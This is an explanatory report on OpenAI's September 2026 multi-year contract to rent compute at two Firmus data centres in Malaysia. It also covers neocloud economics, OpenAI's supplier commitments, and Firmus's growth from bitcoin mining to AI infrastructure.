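# OpenAI's 2026 contract with Firmus for computing capacity in Malaysia

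## How AI companies rent computing capacity, and what OpenAI had rented by September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the Australian company Firmus announced that OpenAI would rent dedicated computing capacity for several years at two data centres that Firmus is developing in Malaysia. Neither company disclosed the contract's value, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI just anchored an Australian company's Malaysian data centres*.

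### Compute, megawatts and the layers of supply

The AI industry calls the processing power of specialised chips "compute". Companies own or rent it to train and run AI models. To train a model, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference. A language model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens, and each token takes some computation, so inference needs more compute as the number of users grows and answers get longer. Michael Intrator, the chief executive of CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, told shareholders in its *2025 Annual Report* that training builds the models and inference "drives the economic returns".

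The industry measures data centres in megawatts (MW) of electric power; a thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW). The electricity supply limits how much equipment a site can hold, whichever chips it uses. A count of chips would mislead, because each generation does more work than the one before. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks data centres by satellite, equates one planned 2 GW site in Texas with 4.2 million H100s, the Nvidia chips that analysts use as a standard for comparison.

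Companies also measure megawatts differently. Some count only the power that reaches the computers (IT megawatts), while others count everything the site draws, including cooling (gross megawatts). Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Adding It Up*, using IREN's disclosures, that the gross figure at IREN, another company that rents out AI chips, is 1.6 times the IT figure. CoreWeave does not say clearly which measure it uses. A comparison of two companies' capacity can therefore be off by half.

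Several businesses supply the computing capacity that AI companies rent to run services such as ChatGPT. Some provide land with a grid connection and electricity, or put up the building and fit it with cooling and electrical equipment. A chip company supplies the processors, and an operator installs them and keeps them running. In the Firmus contract, Malaysia supplies the land, grid connection and power, Nvidia supplies the chips, Firmus builds and operates the site, and OpenAI is the customer. Firmus makes its cooling and electrical units in New South Wales, which The Next Web considers the only really Australian part of the arrangement.

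One company can occupy several of these layers, or rent one and sell the next. For example, a tenant may lease a building, fill it with chips and sell the computing capacity to another company, so adding up announced sums can easily count the same money twice. Renting appeals to AI companies because someone else does the slow work. NVIDIA says its customers can skip choosing a site, buying power, building the facility and getting the hardware to run.

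### What a neocloud sells

A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave, a large one, had more than 850 MW running in 43 data centres at the end of 2025. Firmus is much smaller and previously worked in bitcoin mining.

The big general cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) built their businesses on renting out servers from a shared pool. Their typical customer pays by the hour and returns the server when the job is done. An AI laboratory that needs tens of thousands of linked chips in one place cannot rent them this way, because no pool has that many idle. A neocloud instead reserves a building, or a large part of one, for a single customer for several years. CoreWeave's contracts averaged five years at the end of 2025, up from four a year earlier. They generally begin on a fixed date or when CoreWeave delivers the capacity.

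Most such contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for the reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. The large cloud providers now sign these contracts too. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has minimum-spend contracts of this kind with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic can still end any of the three if the supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it, and it can drop parts of the Microsoft contract that Microsoft does not deliver.

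Describing a contract as "multi-year" also doesn't show how long the customer must keep paying. SpaceX, for example, rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google under contracts that run to 2029, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

That question decides the price. Cape Fear Advisors collected the rates that neoclouds have disclosed, or that follow from their filings, and sorted them by the length of the commitment:

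| Length of the buyer's commitment | Price per megawatt per year |
|---|---|
| Three to six months | about US$40 million |
| Three years | more than US$20 million |
| Five years or more | US$9.7 million to US$18.7 million |

The price differences are approximate because the contracts date from different months and cover different chips and customers, and the short-term figure may be based on a different kind of megawatt from the rest. Still, a buyer who commits for five years clearly gets a large discount.

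Operators accept the low price because the long contract lets them borrow. According to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta pay for their data centres with cash from their other businesses. A neocloud has no such cash, so it must raise outside money to cover its costs between signing a contract and collecting rent on it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2026 that a gigawatt costs about US$50 billion, or US$50 million per megawatt. Few lenders will advance that much before tenants have signed.

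Anchor customers are therefore valuable. These are large customers whose commitments justify building a site and help to finance it. Lenders examine the customer's promise to pay, and charge lower interest when the customer is safer. IREN pays just over 7 per cent on borrowing for its Microsoft contract and 9 per cent on borrowing for customers with weaker credit. But giving an anchor customer a discount can take most of the profit. Microsoft will pay IREN about US$48 million per megawatt over five years, while building costs IREN US$43 million to US$45 million per megawatt, before power, staff and interest.

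OpenAI is a riskier anchor customer than Microsoft. In its annual filing, excerpted in *Wiki/Primary documents*, CoreWeave says that OpenAI, "a private company", committed in March 2025 to pay up to about US$11.9 billion through October 2030. CoreWeave also warns shareholders that its large customers might not pay, and that having so few of them increases the risk.

Contracted capacity is the amount of computing, measured in megawatts of power, that customers have signed for. Operational capacity is the part that is running. Including the OpenAI contract, Firmus put its contracted capacity across all customers at more than 900 MW. Two of its seven data centres were operational, and it was aiming to bring the other five into service over the following 24 months. Neoclouds normally quote contracted capacity because it helps them get loans. The operator has agreed to supply that capacity and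 the customers have agreed to pay for it, but the operator can collect payment only once the chips are running.

### OpenAI as a buyer

Kim Kyung-hoon, the head of OpenAI Korea, told reporters on 9 September 2026 that OpenAI worked closely with Microsoft, its main supplier, in its early years and later added Amazon and Oracle (안, 2026, *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'*, on the Korean news site iNews24). Kim said the suppliers happened to be American because the most influential cloud providers were American, and that OpenAI kept adding more suppliers.

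For a time OpenAI hoped to own data centres as well. In January 2025, at the White House, it announced Stargate, a US$500 billion venture with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank that was to deliver 10 GW. OpenAI staff then toured the United States looking for sites of 800 MW to 1.2 GW, but credit was the obstacle. Longport's *A year after the White House press conference, OpenAI's $500 billion "Stargate* reported that lenders would have charged OpenAI a high price, and that it was much cheaper for a company with better credit, such as Oracle, to sign the lease and pass the capacity on. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI and SoftBank fought over control of one Texas site until they agreed that SoftBank would own and develop it, while OpenAI would decide the design and hold a long lease.

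According to Chen's *Stargate delays push OpenAI to seek cloud compute alternatives*, by February 2026 the Stargate joint venture had no staff and no data centre under development, and OpenAI was turning to cloud companies and other kinds of chip to fill the gap. But Epoch AI found Nvidia chips running that April at the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas. The Stargate name had come to cover a set of separate contracts under which OpenAI rents computing capacity that other companies own. The Firmus contract follows the same pattern but does not use the name.

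The fullest recent count of OpenAI's signed contracts, published by AIStockWire on 14 November 2026, totals US$730.4 billion at face value. A separate estimate of the main contracts by Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, agrees closely with that count. 杨 (2026) summarises Moerdler's estimate in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*.

| Supplier | OpenAI's commitment | What is public about it |
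|---|---|---|
| Oracle | about US$300 billion | Stargate data centres; no published cancellation terms |
| Microsoft | US$250 billion | Azure cloud services, agreed in October 2025; no published cancellation terms |
| Amazon | US$138 billion | no published cancellation terms |
| CoreWeave | up to US$22.4 billion | a ceiling, with no guaranteed minimum; OpenAI can cancel part |
| Cerebras | about US$20 billion | chips used mainly for inference; OpenAI can cancel part |

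The figure for Cerebras, an American chip maker, is the US$42.4 billion that AIStockWire gives for Cerebras and CoreWeave together, minus CoreWeave's ceiling. It is about double the amount first reported in January 2026, when Digital Watch's *Cerebras to supply large-scale AI compute for OpenAI* put the contract at more than US$10 billion for up to 750 MW through 2028. The five rows add up to AIStockWire's total, so that total includes nothing for Firmus.

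OpenAI pays this money gradually, as suppliers deliver the capacity in batches and each batch goes into service. The big contracts typically run for five to eight years. If every contract runs to plan, Moerdler expects OpenAI to spend US$614 billion by 2030, with annual spending peaking at US$184 billion in 2031. Late construction or cancelled projects would reduce or postpone those payments.

OpenAI's planned spending on compute differs from what it has signed for, and the plan changed considerably in 2026. In February OpenAI told investors to expect about US$600 billion by 2030, a figure it presented as a moderation. In July the plan was reported to be rising to US$750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). A presentation OpenAI prepared that month for a computing deal gave US$856 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn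 for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Stan cautions that the last figure covers "infrastructure" as well as compute, so part of the rise may come from a change of definition.

Over the same months, OpenAI's forecast of the cash it would burn between 2026 and 2030 fell from about US$305 billion to US$278 billion. Spending can rise while cash burn falls because partners finance much of the construction. Firmus, one of these partners, has to raise the money for the Malaysian sites, and OpenAI pays rent afterwards.

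OpenAI's revenue for 2026 is roughly US$36 billion. Its signed contracts total about twenty times that, but the bills are spread over many years, so it is more useful to compare revenue with the peak annual bill. Moerdler's figure for that peak, US$184 billion in 2031, is about half of the US$350 billion in revenue that OpenAI projects for 2030. The contracts are therefore affordable if revenue grows nearly tenfold in four years. If it does not, OpenAI will need new investors or easier terms, and suppliers without a large business of their own would be hurt first. Moerdler likewise sees little near-term danger for the big clouds and more for specialised suppliers that depend on expensive borrowing and steady rental demand.

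Investors watch OpenAI's revenue closely. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, was approaching US$50 billion at the end of September, below the figure of about US$70 billion that had been circulating. OpenAI's sales had not fallen. *Adding It Up: The Other Side of the Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that investors had adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to match the way Anthropic counts revenue. CoreWeave's shares nevertheless fell 8 per cent that day and Oracle's 6 per cent.

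OpenAI also pulled back from particular places in 2026. Early in the year it declined to take more capacity at Abilene, according to Gardizy's *The Real Reason OpenAI Walked Away From an Oracle Stargate Expansion*. The site was to have grown to 2.1 GW, but OpenAI chose to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft has since taken up the neighbouring 900 MW. On 9 April OpenAI paused Stargate UK and said regulation and energy costs had to improve first, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026).

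In these two cases OpenAI turned down an expansion and suspended a plan, but it broke no publicly known contract. The largest contract, with Oracle, was still in place in November. Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, reports that Oracle said that month it had the money to deliver its side in full and dismissed in advance any report to the contrary. For a supplier, the stage an agreement has reached matters more than its headline, and South Korea is the clearest example.

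### South Korea and Singapore

In October 2025 OpenAI announced partnerships with Samsung and SK, two of South Korea's largest business groups, after a meeting with President Lee Jae-myung in Seoul. The partnerships aimed to provide more memory chips for OpenAI's suppliers and more data centres in Korea. SK Telecom was to build a data centre for OpenAI in the south-west of the country, while Samsung SDS, Samsung's computing services company, was to design, build and operate data centres, according to Lokmat Times' *OpenAI's Stargate Project moves ahead with Samsung and SK in South Korea*. All the agreements were preliminary. Their best-known figure, memory chips from 900,000 silicon wafers a month, was a target that did not commit anyone to buy, as Jie (2026) makes clear in *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*.

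In February 2026 the Korean plan was to break ground in March, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Accelerates Collaboration with Samsung and SK*. In the week of the Firmus announcement in September, Korean media were describing the project as stalled. Unnamed sources said the companies could not find a site with enough electricity and water. SK said there had been no progress since the letter of intent, and OpenAI would say only that the project was under discussion. ServerNews' *Firmus развернёт для OpenAI ИИ ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026) covered the Firmus contract and the stalled Korean project together.

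Kim Kyung-hoon gave another explanation on 9 September, saying the work was taking longer than expected because technology had moved so fast that the data centre OpenAI had imagined in October 2025 was no longer quite the one it needed. Both accounts may be true, since a redesign that needs more power makes a site harder to find. But Korea can evidently still host large data centres. Amazon and SK were building one in Ulsan in November, when OpenAI was still in talks (김, 2026, *한국이 AI 데이터센터 명당?*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had visited Samsung and SK just over a week before. Memory chips were so scarce that Samsung had sold its whole 2027 supply of the kind that AI processors use.

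The important difference between OpenAI's efforts in Korea and Malaysia is that it signed letters of intent in Korea and a contract for capacity with Firmus. No source says that OpenAI went to Malaysia because its effort in Korea had stalled. The two efforts probably overlapped, because a multi-year contract for two sites takes time to negotiate.

The OpenAI for Singapore programme, sometimes mentioned alongside the Malaysian contract, is about staff rather than data centres. OpenAI is expanding its applied engineering team in Singapore, which adapts its models to customers' needs.

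### Why rent in Asia

Sachin Katti of OpenAI said that the capacity from the Malaysian contract would add to the company's global supply and help it meet demand in the region and worldwide, according to techpartner.news' *Firmus signs OpenAI as anchor customer, expands into Malaysia* (2026). OpenAI did not reserve the Malaysian chips for Asian users, so they may also process questions from users in Europe. eWeek's *OpenAI Expands in Malaysia* emphasizes growing demand across Asia, a narrower reason than the one OpenAI gave.

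Available power is probably the strongest of the other reasons, though OpenAI has not given it for Malaysia. OpenAI cited energy costs as a reason for the pause in Britain, and reports from Korea also suggest that power was a factor. Building in the United States has become harder too. According to *사막에 지어야 할지도…데이터센터 전략 다시 짜는 美 AI 기업들* (남, 2026), after the midterm elections of November 2026 Altman raised the idea of putting data centres in the desert, and Meta and Anthropic were looking at sites abroad. The elections came two months after the Firmus contract and cannot have caused it, but they make capacity outside the United States more valuable.

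OpenAI has also talked about speed, again for a different country: in December 2025 Kim called time the most crucial factor in building the Korean data centre. Whether Malaysia is faster than Texas depends on when Firmus delivers. Firmus's 24-month target runs to September 2028. Epoch AI expects the 2 GW Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, to be complete in the last quarter of 2028, though nothing was running there in April 2026. The Malaysian site would therefore save OpenAI very little time if it opened at the end of Firmus's window, but substantially more if it opened in 2027.

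Renting computing capacity close to users shortens response times, but the benefit is small for many uses. Light in a glass fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes roughly a seventh of a second to go from Kuala Lumpur to California and back, and somewhat longer on real cable routes. A person waiting several seconds for a written answer will hardly notice this delay. It is more of a nuisance in a spoken conversation, and it adds up when a program sends the model hundreds of requests one after another. Where users are hardly matters for training. OpenAI did not mention response time when it explained the contract.

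Some governments and companies want their data processed inside their own country. Kim said in September that OpenAI was talking to several Korean operators about what it calls inference residency, which means running the models for Korean customers on machines in Korea. Capacity in Malaysia cannot serve Korean customers who require this, but it can serve Malaysian customers with the same requirement and customers elsewhere whose rules let their data leave the country.

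## How Firmus went from bitcoin mining to renting out AI chips, 2019 to August 2026

Oliver Curtis, Tim Rosenfield and Jonathan Levee founded Firmus in 2019 to mine bitcoin, according to Startup Daily's *AI data centre startup Firmus valuation trebles to $6 billion* (2025). When OpenAI signed its contract, the company had been renting out AI chips for about three years. Curtis and Rosenfield are now its co-chief executives.

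A Sydney jury convicted Curtis in 2016 of conspiring to commit insider trading, and he served a year in prison before he started Firmus. The conviction drew attention again as Firmus prepared to sell shares to the public. *The ex-convict and the $10 billion AI bet shaking Australian markets* (2026) presented his return as either a redemption or something investors and regulators should ask about before the listing.

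### From bitcoin to AI servers

Bitcoin miners earn coins by running computers that guess numbers around the clock. Electricity is their main running cost, and some of it is used for cooling. Firmus set out to reduce the electricity needed for cooling. According to Intelligent Data Centres, it submerged the servers in a biodegradable fluid that does not conduct electricity and removes heat about 1,000 times more effectively than air.

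Rosenfield told Intelligent CIO APAC that the founders quickly saw uses for the design outside cryptocurrency. He put its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power a site draws divided by the power that reaches the computers, at 1.03, meaning that cooling and other overheads added only 3 per cent. He also said one rack could hold 100 kilowatts of equipment, roughly ten times as much as an ordinary air-cooled rack of the time. That density turned out to matter a great deal for AI. Processors that train a model together exchange data constantly, so operators want them close to one another, which makes them hard to cool.

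Accounts differ on where the company began. Sean's *What Does Firmus Do?* (2026) places the bitcoin business in Sydney. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) gives Tasmania as the headquarters, and Baxtel's data centre directory entry, *Firmus*, says the company has run a research site in Launceston, in northern Tasmania, since 2019. The founders most likely worked from Sydney and kept their machines in Launceston. The head office has also moved. Capital Brief's *Firmus lands $500m equity raise to expand AI factory rollout* put it in Singapore in November 2025, and by August 2026 Firmus described itself as a Sydney company.

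Firmus' timeline in *Founded to rethink how AI infrastructure is built, deployed and run* shows a gradual turn to AI. Firmus finished its first research on the cooling system in 2020, completed an immersion-cooled hall in 2021 and had a full AI computing platform in 2022. In 2023 it opened a cloud service in Singapore, which made it a neocloud. Firmus credits two early directors, Nick Curtis and Ted Pretty, with guiding it from research into full operation. Both have since left the board.

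Firmus lists two locations in Singapore. At Loyang it refitted part of an existing facility, and at Media Hub it turned a basement car park into a 3 MW data centre. Sean estimates that Firmus had about 46 MW running in November 2026, including 42 MW in Melbourne, which leaves roughly 4 MW for Singapore. That would power fewer than 2,000 of the processors Firmus later bought for Australia. It was enough to serve researchers, companies and government bodies, and to show that the cooling worked, but too little for an AI laboratory that wanted tens of thousands of linked chips.

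### Project Southgate

Firmus's first large project was a campus in Launceston called Project Southgate. Firmus (2025) announced in July that the Tasmanian government had created a special zone for "AI factories", Firmus and Nvidia's name for data centres built to run AI chips. The first stage was to provide 44 MW and then 90 MW by 2026. A second stage would add 300 MW, if the authorities approved it.

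Tasmania gets most of its electricity from hydroelectric dams, and Firmus planned to use this as a selling point. Rosenfield said the campus would produce a "green AI token", meaning model output that customers would know was produced with renewable power. The state's premier, Jeremy Rockliff, saw the project as a way to use clean energy to create jobs.

Firmus (2025) said in September that the Launceston campus would hold 36,000 Nvidia processors. A month later it announced an alliance with Nvidia and CDC Data Centres, a Canberra-based developer, and expanded Southgate into a national programme with further sites in Melbourne, Canberra, Sydney and Perth. The target rose to 1.6 GW through 2028, four times the July figure, at a cost of up to A$73.3 billion. Firmus (2025) also promised up to 20,700 direct jobs and support for up to 5.1 GW of new renewable generation and storage.

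In this alliance, CDC would provide the data centre buildings, and Firmus would fill them with Nvidia's chips and rent out the computing capacity. Nvidia also planned to use part of the Melbourne site for its own cloud service, DGX Cloud.

The firm commitment was much smaller than 1.6 GW. Infratil, a New Zealand investment company that part-owns CDC, told its shareholders in *CDC confirms new AI data centre contract* (2025) that the first stage relied on about 40 MW at a CDC site in Melbourne, or 2.5 per cent of the 1.6 GW. The full programme would have cost more than 200 times the A$330 million that Firmus had raised the month before.

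The stated costs are hard to reconcile. A$73.3 billion for 1.6 GW is about US$30 million per megawatt, well below the US$50 million that Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave a year later. Sources also disagree about which sites the first stage's cost of A$4.5 billion, or about US$2.9 billion, covers. Firmus's announcement assigned it to Melbourne, Energy Connects' *Nvidia Partners in $2.9 Billion Australia Data Center Drive* (2025) to 150 MW across Melbourne and Tasmania, and Dina's *Firmus seeks $5bn in its ASX float at a $10.5bn value* (2026) to Launceston. Epoch AI's *Southgate Melbourne* (2026) estimates that the Melbourne site cost US$1.6 billion, so the first-stage figure probably covered some of the work in Tasmania too.

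Firmus's Launceston campus in Tasmania fell behind schedule. In October 2025 Firmus had promised up to 150 MW across Melbourne and Tasmania by mid-2026. By March 2026 it expected to complete the Tasmanian campus late that year, with about 36,800 processors. That month the Tasmanian electricity retailer Aurora Energy agreed to supply Firmus for three years from August 2026, rising to a maximum of 104 MW from November (Aurora Energy, 2026). But Baxtel reported that in early October the first of the two 42 MW halls had only just reached its full height. The second was further behind, so the campus could not have used anything like 104 MW in November. Baxtel now gives 2027 as the opening date.

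Firmus also kept changing what it was offering investors. Capital Brief's *What will Oliver Curtis' AI infrastructure company Firmus look like* points out that the first institutions to invest, in September 2025, were backing a renewable-powered campus in Launceston. A month later they owned part of a national programme, and by June 2026 they owned part of an Indonesian project too. Firmus and CDC agreed during 2026 not to go ahead with the national programme, but Firmus kept using the Southgate name for its Australian sites.

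### The Melbourne contract

Firmus ordered 18,500 GB300 processors for Melbourne. The GB300, Nvidia's leading AI product in 2025, comes in liquid-cooled racks of 72. In October 2025 Firmus said companies, universities, government bodies and start-ups across Australia would be able to use these chips through its cloud service.

Almost all of them went to one customer instead. Firmus (2026) announced on 2 March that a "leading global technology company" had signed a long-term contract for about 18,400 GB300s at the Melbourne site. Firmus did not name the customer, and neither did Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed AI Startup Firmus Signs New Contract Ahead of IPO* (2026). Sean identifies the customer as Meta, the owner of Facebook.

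The contract was somewhat at odds with Firmus's presentation of Southgate as "sovereign" infrastructure that would give Australia its own AI capacity. The data centre is in Australia and Firmus owns the chips, but Meta, an American company, uses them. The contract made commercial sense because Firmus had just arranged to borrow a great deal, and a lender would much rather rely on Meta's promise to pay than on those of several hundred start-ups. According to Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised Firmus, a US$10 billion loan agreed in February was to pay for the Melbourne equipment first.

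Firmus said the contract was worth several billion dollars but did not give a figure or specify the currency. Cape Fear Advisors puts prices for commitments of five years or more at US$9.7 million to US$18.7 million per megawatt per year, and Epoch AI puts the Melbourne site at 41 MW of computing power. At those prices, Firmus would collect roughly US$400 million to US$770 million a year, or US$2 billion to US$3.8 billion over five years. "Several billion" is therefore plausible for a five-year contract, though the contract's actual length is not public.

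The chips were due to come online by April 2026. Epoch AI counted 30 large cooling units on the roof in satellite images from October 2025 and 53 in images from May 2026. The 53 units were more than enough to cool 18,400 processors, but construction still looked unfinished, and Epoch AI estimated that the site would start operating around 9 August.

A photograph of a roof cannot show whether the computers inside are running, but Firmus's accounts support the later date. Sean reports that Firmus's revenue for the year to 30 June 2026 was US$50.8 million. At the rates above, three months of rent from a full Melbourne site would have come to about US$100 million, twice that total, so Melbourne cannot have been earning full rent from April. Only US$1,327 of the revenue came from Australia, but this proves little by itself because companies sometimes book revenue in a different country from the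 one where the machines are.

### The Batam campus

In June 2026 Firmus (2026) announced a 360 MW campus on Batam, an Indonesian island just south of Singapore. It would be almost nine times the size of the Melbourne site. Firmus is developing it with DayOne, a Singapore-based data centre company, and according to Dina it is due to open in the first quarter of 2027. The agreement behind the project runs until 2034 and covers up to 170,000 Nvidia processors, which Firmus is due to receive through 2027 and 2028.

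Unlike in Melbourne, Firmus intends to rent its Batam capacity mainly to what it calls "AI-natives", young companies whose whole business is AI. These companies often need chips before lenders are willing to provide financing, so Nvidia supports their credit and takes a share of the rental revenue, in addition to what it earns from selling Firmus the chips.

Firmus said it expected between US$25 billion and US$30 billion from committed customer contracts during the first six years. Some outlets misreported this as an annual figure, but The Next Web's *Nvidia-backed Firmus will build a 360MW AI data centre in Indonesia* gave it as a six-year total. Spread evenly, that is between US$4.2 billion and US$5 billion a year, or about US$12 million to US$14 million per megawatt, which is an ordinary price for a long contract. Earning US$25 billion a year from the same 360MW campus would require nearly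 US$70 million per megawatt, far above the roughly US$40 million that neoclouds charge even for commitments of a few months.

The even spread is a simplification. The chips arrive over two years, so the early years will bring in less than the later ones. The forecast depends on Firmus opening the campus on time and its customers staying in business.

### Who invested, and at what price

Firmus funded its growth partly by selling new shares to investors in private rounds, each of which set a value for the whole company. The valuations below are "post-money", meaning they include the cash raised in the round.

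| Date | Sum | Investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 September 2025 | A$330 million (US$220 million) | Ellerston Capital as lead, Nvidia, other Australian institutions | A$1.85 billion (US$1.2 billion) |
| 14 November 2025 | A$500 million (US$325 million) | Nvidia and Ellerston, according to an unnamed source | about A$6 billion (US$3.9 billion) |
| April 2026 | US$505 million | Coatue as lead, Nvidia | US$5.5 billion |
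| 7 August 2026 | US$2 billion | Coatue, Nvidia, Blackstone, Jane Street | more than US$10.5 billion |

Ellerston is an Australian fund manager, Coatue and Blackstone are large American investment firms, and Jane Street is an American trading company. The US dollar values for September come from The Tech Capital's *Firmus raises $220.1 million to build green AI factory in Tasmania*. Firmus' *Capital Raise to Expand Project Southgate Nationally* (November 2025) did not name the investors. The names in the table come from Murdoch and Biju (2025), *Nvidia-backed Australian AI company Firmus raises $325 million*, and the US dollar valuation comes from SiliconANGLE (2025).

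Firmus's valuation rose most steeply between the first two rounds, more than trebling in eight weeks. Firmus opened no large site in that time, but its plan grew from one campus in Tasmania to 1.6 GW across Australia, with Nvidia and CDC as partners. Investors in November were therefore paying mainly for a programme that Firmus has since given up.

Firmus's valuation rose from US$5.5 billion in April to US$10.5 billion in August, but US$2 billion of the new figure was the investors' own cash. Without it, they valued the existing business at about US$8.5 billion, roughly 55 per cent more than in April. Firmus could now show investors a large customer in Melbourne and Nvidia's support for Batam. The price was still about 200 times the company's revenue for the year to June.

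In April, Firmus (2026) said the new round would bring the equity it had raised over six months to US$1.35 billion, and Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Data Center Builder Firmus Raises $505 Million* (2026) repeated the total. The three rounds in the table up to that point add up to US$1.05 billion, about US$300 million less. Firmus may have sold other shares without announcing it. Its later statement that it had raised more than US$3 billion over the year to August is consistent with the table.

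Some lists of Firmus's funding show a far larger sum. *Firmus raises $2.8b for AI factory expansion* (Gliddon, 2026) includes A$14.2 billion for February 2026, which is the US$10 billion loan and did not give the lenders a share of the company. The "$2.8b" in the title is the August round in Australian dollars.

Firmus (2026) said it would use the August funding to speed up construction in Australia and prepare to expand elsewhere in Asia and the Pacific.

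### What Firmus had built by the end of August 2026

Firmus had far more capacity in its plans than in operation:

| Site | Size | State at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | about 4 MW | running |
| Melbourne | about 42 MW | running since about 9 August, by Epoch AI's estimate |
| Launceston, Tasmania | 84 MW in two halls | under construction |
| Batam, Indonesia | 360 MW | early work, with opening due in the first quarter of 2027 |
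| Bell Bay, Tasmania | 288 MW | application for planning permission |
| Canberra, Sydney and Perth | part of the 1.6 GW plan | announced in 2025, with no reported construction |

Less than a tenth of the 490 MW in the first four rows was running, and almost all of that had started within the month. Melbourne was also an easier job than the later sites because CDC already had a building there for Firmus to equip. The building had 30 cooling units on its roof before Firmus's part opened. In Launceston, Firmus was also building the halls, on empty land, and that project was running late.

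## What OpenAI and Firmus agreed on 8 September 2026

Firmus had about 46 MW running when it announced its agreement with OpenAI. It published the announcement from Sydney, with a statement from an OpenAI executive (Firmus, 2026). Neither company has published the contract, so the evidence for what they agreed is mostly a press release.

One sentence in the release describes the purchase. OpenAI "will contract dedicated AI compute capacity" from two Firmus sites in Malaysia under a "multi-year strategic partnership". Most of the rest covers Firmus's total capacity, other sites and equipment. The headline mentions the 900 MW of contracted capacity before OpenAI. Investors were an obvious audience, because Firmus was arranging to meet them the following week about a stock market listing, as The Next Web noted at the time.

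### What the wording commits each company to

"Will contract" could mean that OpenAI has already signed for the capacity and the future tense refers to the day the sites open. It could also mean that the two companies have signed a framework, and OpenAI will place a separate order for each site later. The difference matters to lenders because they can lend against a signed order but hardly against an intention to place one.

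OpenAI had probably signed a contract, because Firmus added the partnership to its contracted capacity the same day, and that figure should include only capacity that a customer has signed for. techpartner.news reported that Firmus "has signed" OpenAI, and so did w.media's *Firmus signs OpenAI as anchor while contracted capacity passes 900 MW* (2026), but both reports followed the announcement and add little to it. A month later, when Firmus had already offered its shares to investors, Information Age's *Australian data centre company Firmus scraps ASX float* (2026) still listed OpenAI and Meta as signed clients, which is slightly better evidence but still second-hand.

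Sean describes Firmus's contracts in general as multi-year and take-or-pay. If the OpenAI contract follows that pattern, Firmus will have a dependable income from Malaysia once the chips are running, even if OpenAI leaves some of them idle.

Take-or-pay gives Firmus less protection before the sites open, because customers usually start paying on delivery. A contract of this kind may also let the customer leave or pay less if the supplier is very late. Neither company has said whether OpenAI can do either, or whether Firmus would owe it compensation for a delay. These may be the most important undisclosed terms of the contract, since the Launceston campus is already behind schedule.

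They also don't know whether anyone guarantees OpenAI's payments. At Batam, Nvidia supports the credit of Firmus's younger customers in return for a share of the rent. Firmus announced no such arrangement for Malaysia, so its lenders may have to rely on OpenAI's own promise to pay.

The price is hard to estimate from "multi-year" alone, because neoclouds charge much less per megawatt for longer commitments. Firmus's other large project, in Batam, suggests a long contract, because Firmus forecast revenue over "the first six years" of that partnership. But Batam has different customers, and OpenAI may have negotiated a different length.

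"Dedicated" means that no other customer will use OpenAI's chips. OpenAI won't necessarily fill both sites, since the capacity comes "from" them, and Firmus could rent whatever remains to someone else.

Firmus called OpenAI "an anchor customer", which allows for others, and Meta is already one in Melbourne. Firmus also said the partnership would support additional capacity across its whole platform. OpenAI is renting only in Malaysia, so the benefit elsewhere is presumably that a famous customer makes it easier to raise money for the other sites.

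The 24-month timetable is a target for all five sites under development to be "ready-for-service", meaning each can start serving its customer. Firmus set no separate date for either Malaysian site, and eWeek described both as planned data centres.

Firmus's profit forecast seems to depend on a faster schedule. According to The Bull's *Firmus IPO (ASX* (2026), the forecast for the 2028 financial year assumed that all the planned sites would be fully operational. That financial year ends on 30 June 2028, more than two months before the 24 months end. Either Firmus expected to finish early, or the forecast showed a full year's profit at the rate reached once every site was running. Information Age wrote in October that the immediate challenge was finding the capital to keep the projects on time.

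### What the companies left out

Firmus and OpenAI did not announce the contract's price or length, how many megawatts OpenAI will get, or the names and opening dates of the two sites. They also gave no terms for cancellation, guarantees or late delivery. In later coverage, Sean places Firmus's Malaysian capacity in Kuala Lumpur.

Firmus named OpenAI as its customer in Malaysia but gave no figures for the contract. It had given figures for its earlier contracts. In March it disclosed the number of chips in Melbourne but withheld the customer's name, Bloomberg reported. In June it gave the size of the Batam campus, the maximum number of processors and the revenue it expected, again without naming the customers.

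OpenAI doesn't always keep such figures private. When it signed with the chip maker Cerebras in January 2026, both a sum and a number of megawatts became public. OpenAI may have wanted more secrecy this time, perhaps because it was negotiating with other suppliers in the region. OpenAI and Firmus also may not have settled the final size of each site yet.

### What the 900 MW includes

The total of more than 900 MW in the announcement is "across all customers", not for OpenAI alone. It also includes Meta in Melbourne, the start-ups that are to use Batam, and any customers that Firmus has not named.

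Sean counts 46 MW running and about 865 MW under construction or planned in Tasmania, Batam and Kuala Lumpur, so about 5 per cent of the 911 MW total was operating. If Firmus's figure refers to the same sites, the company had sold about 99 per cent of that total.

Selling capacity in advance protects Firmus from building data halls that have no customers, so nearly all of the remaining risk lies in construction and finance. The Next Web warned that data centre projects usually fail after capacity is contracted but before it is delivered.

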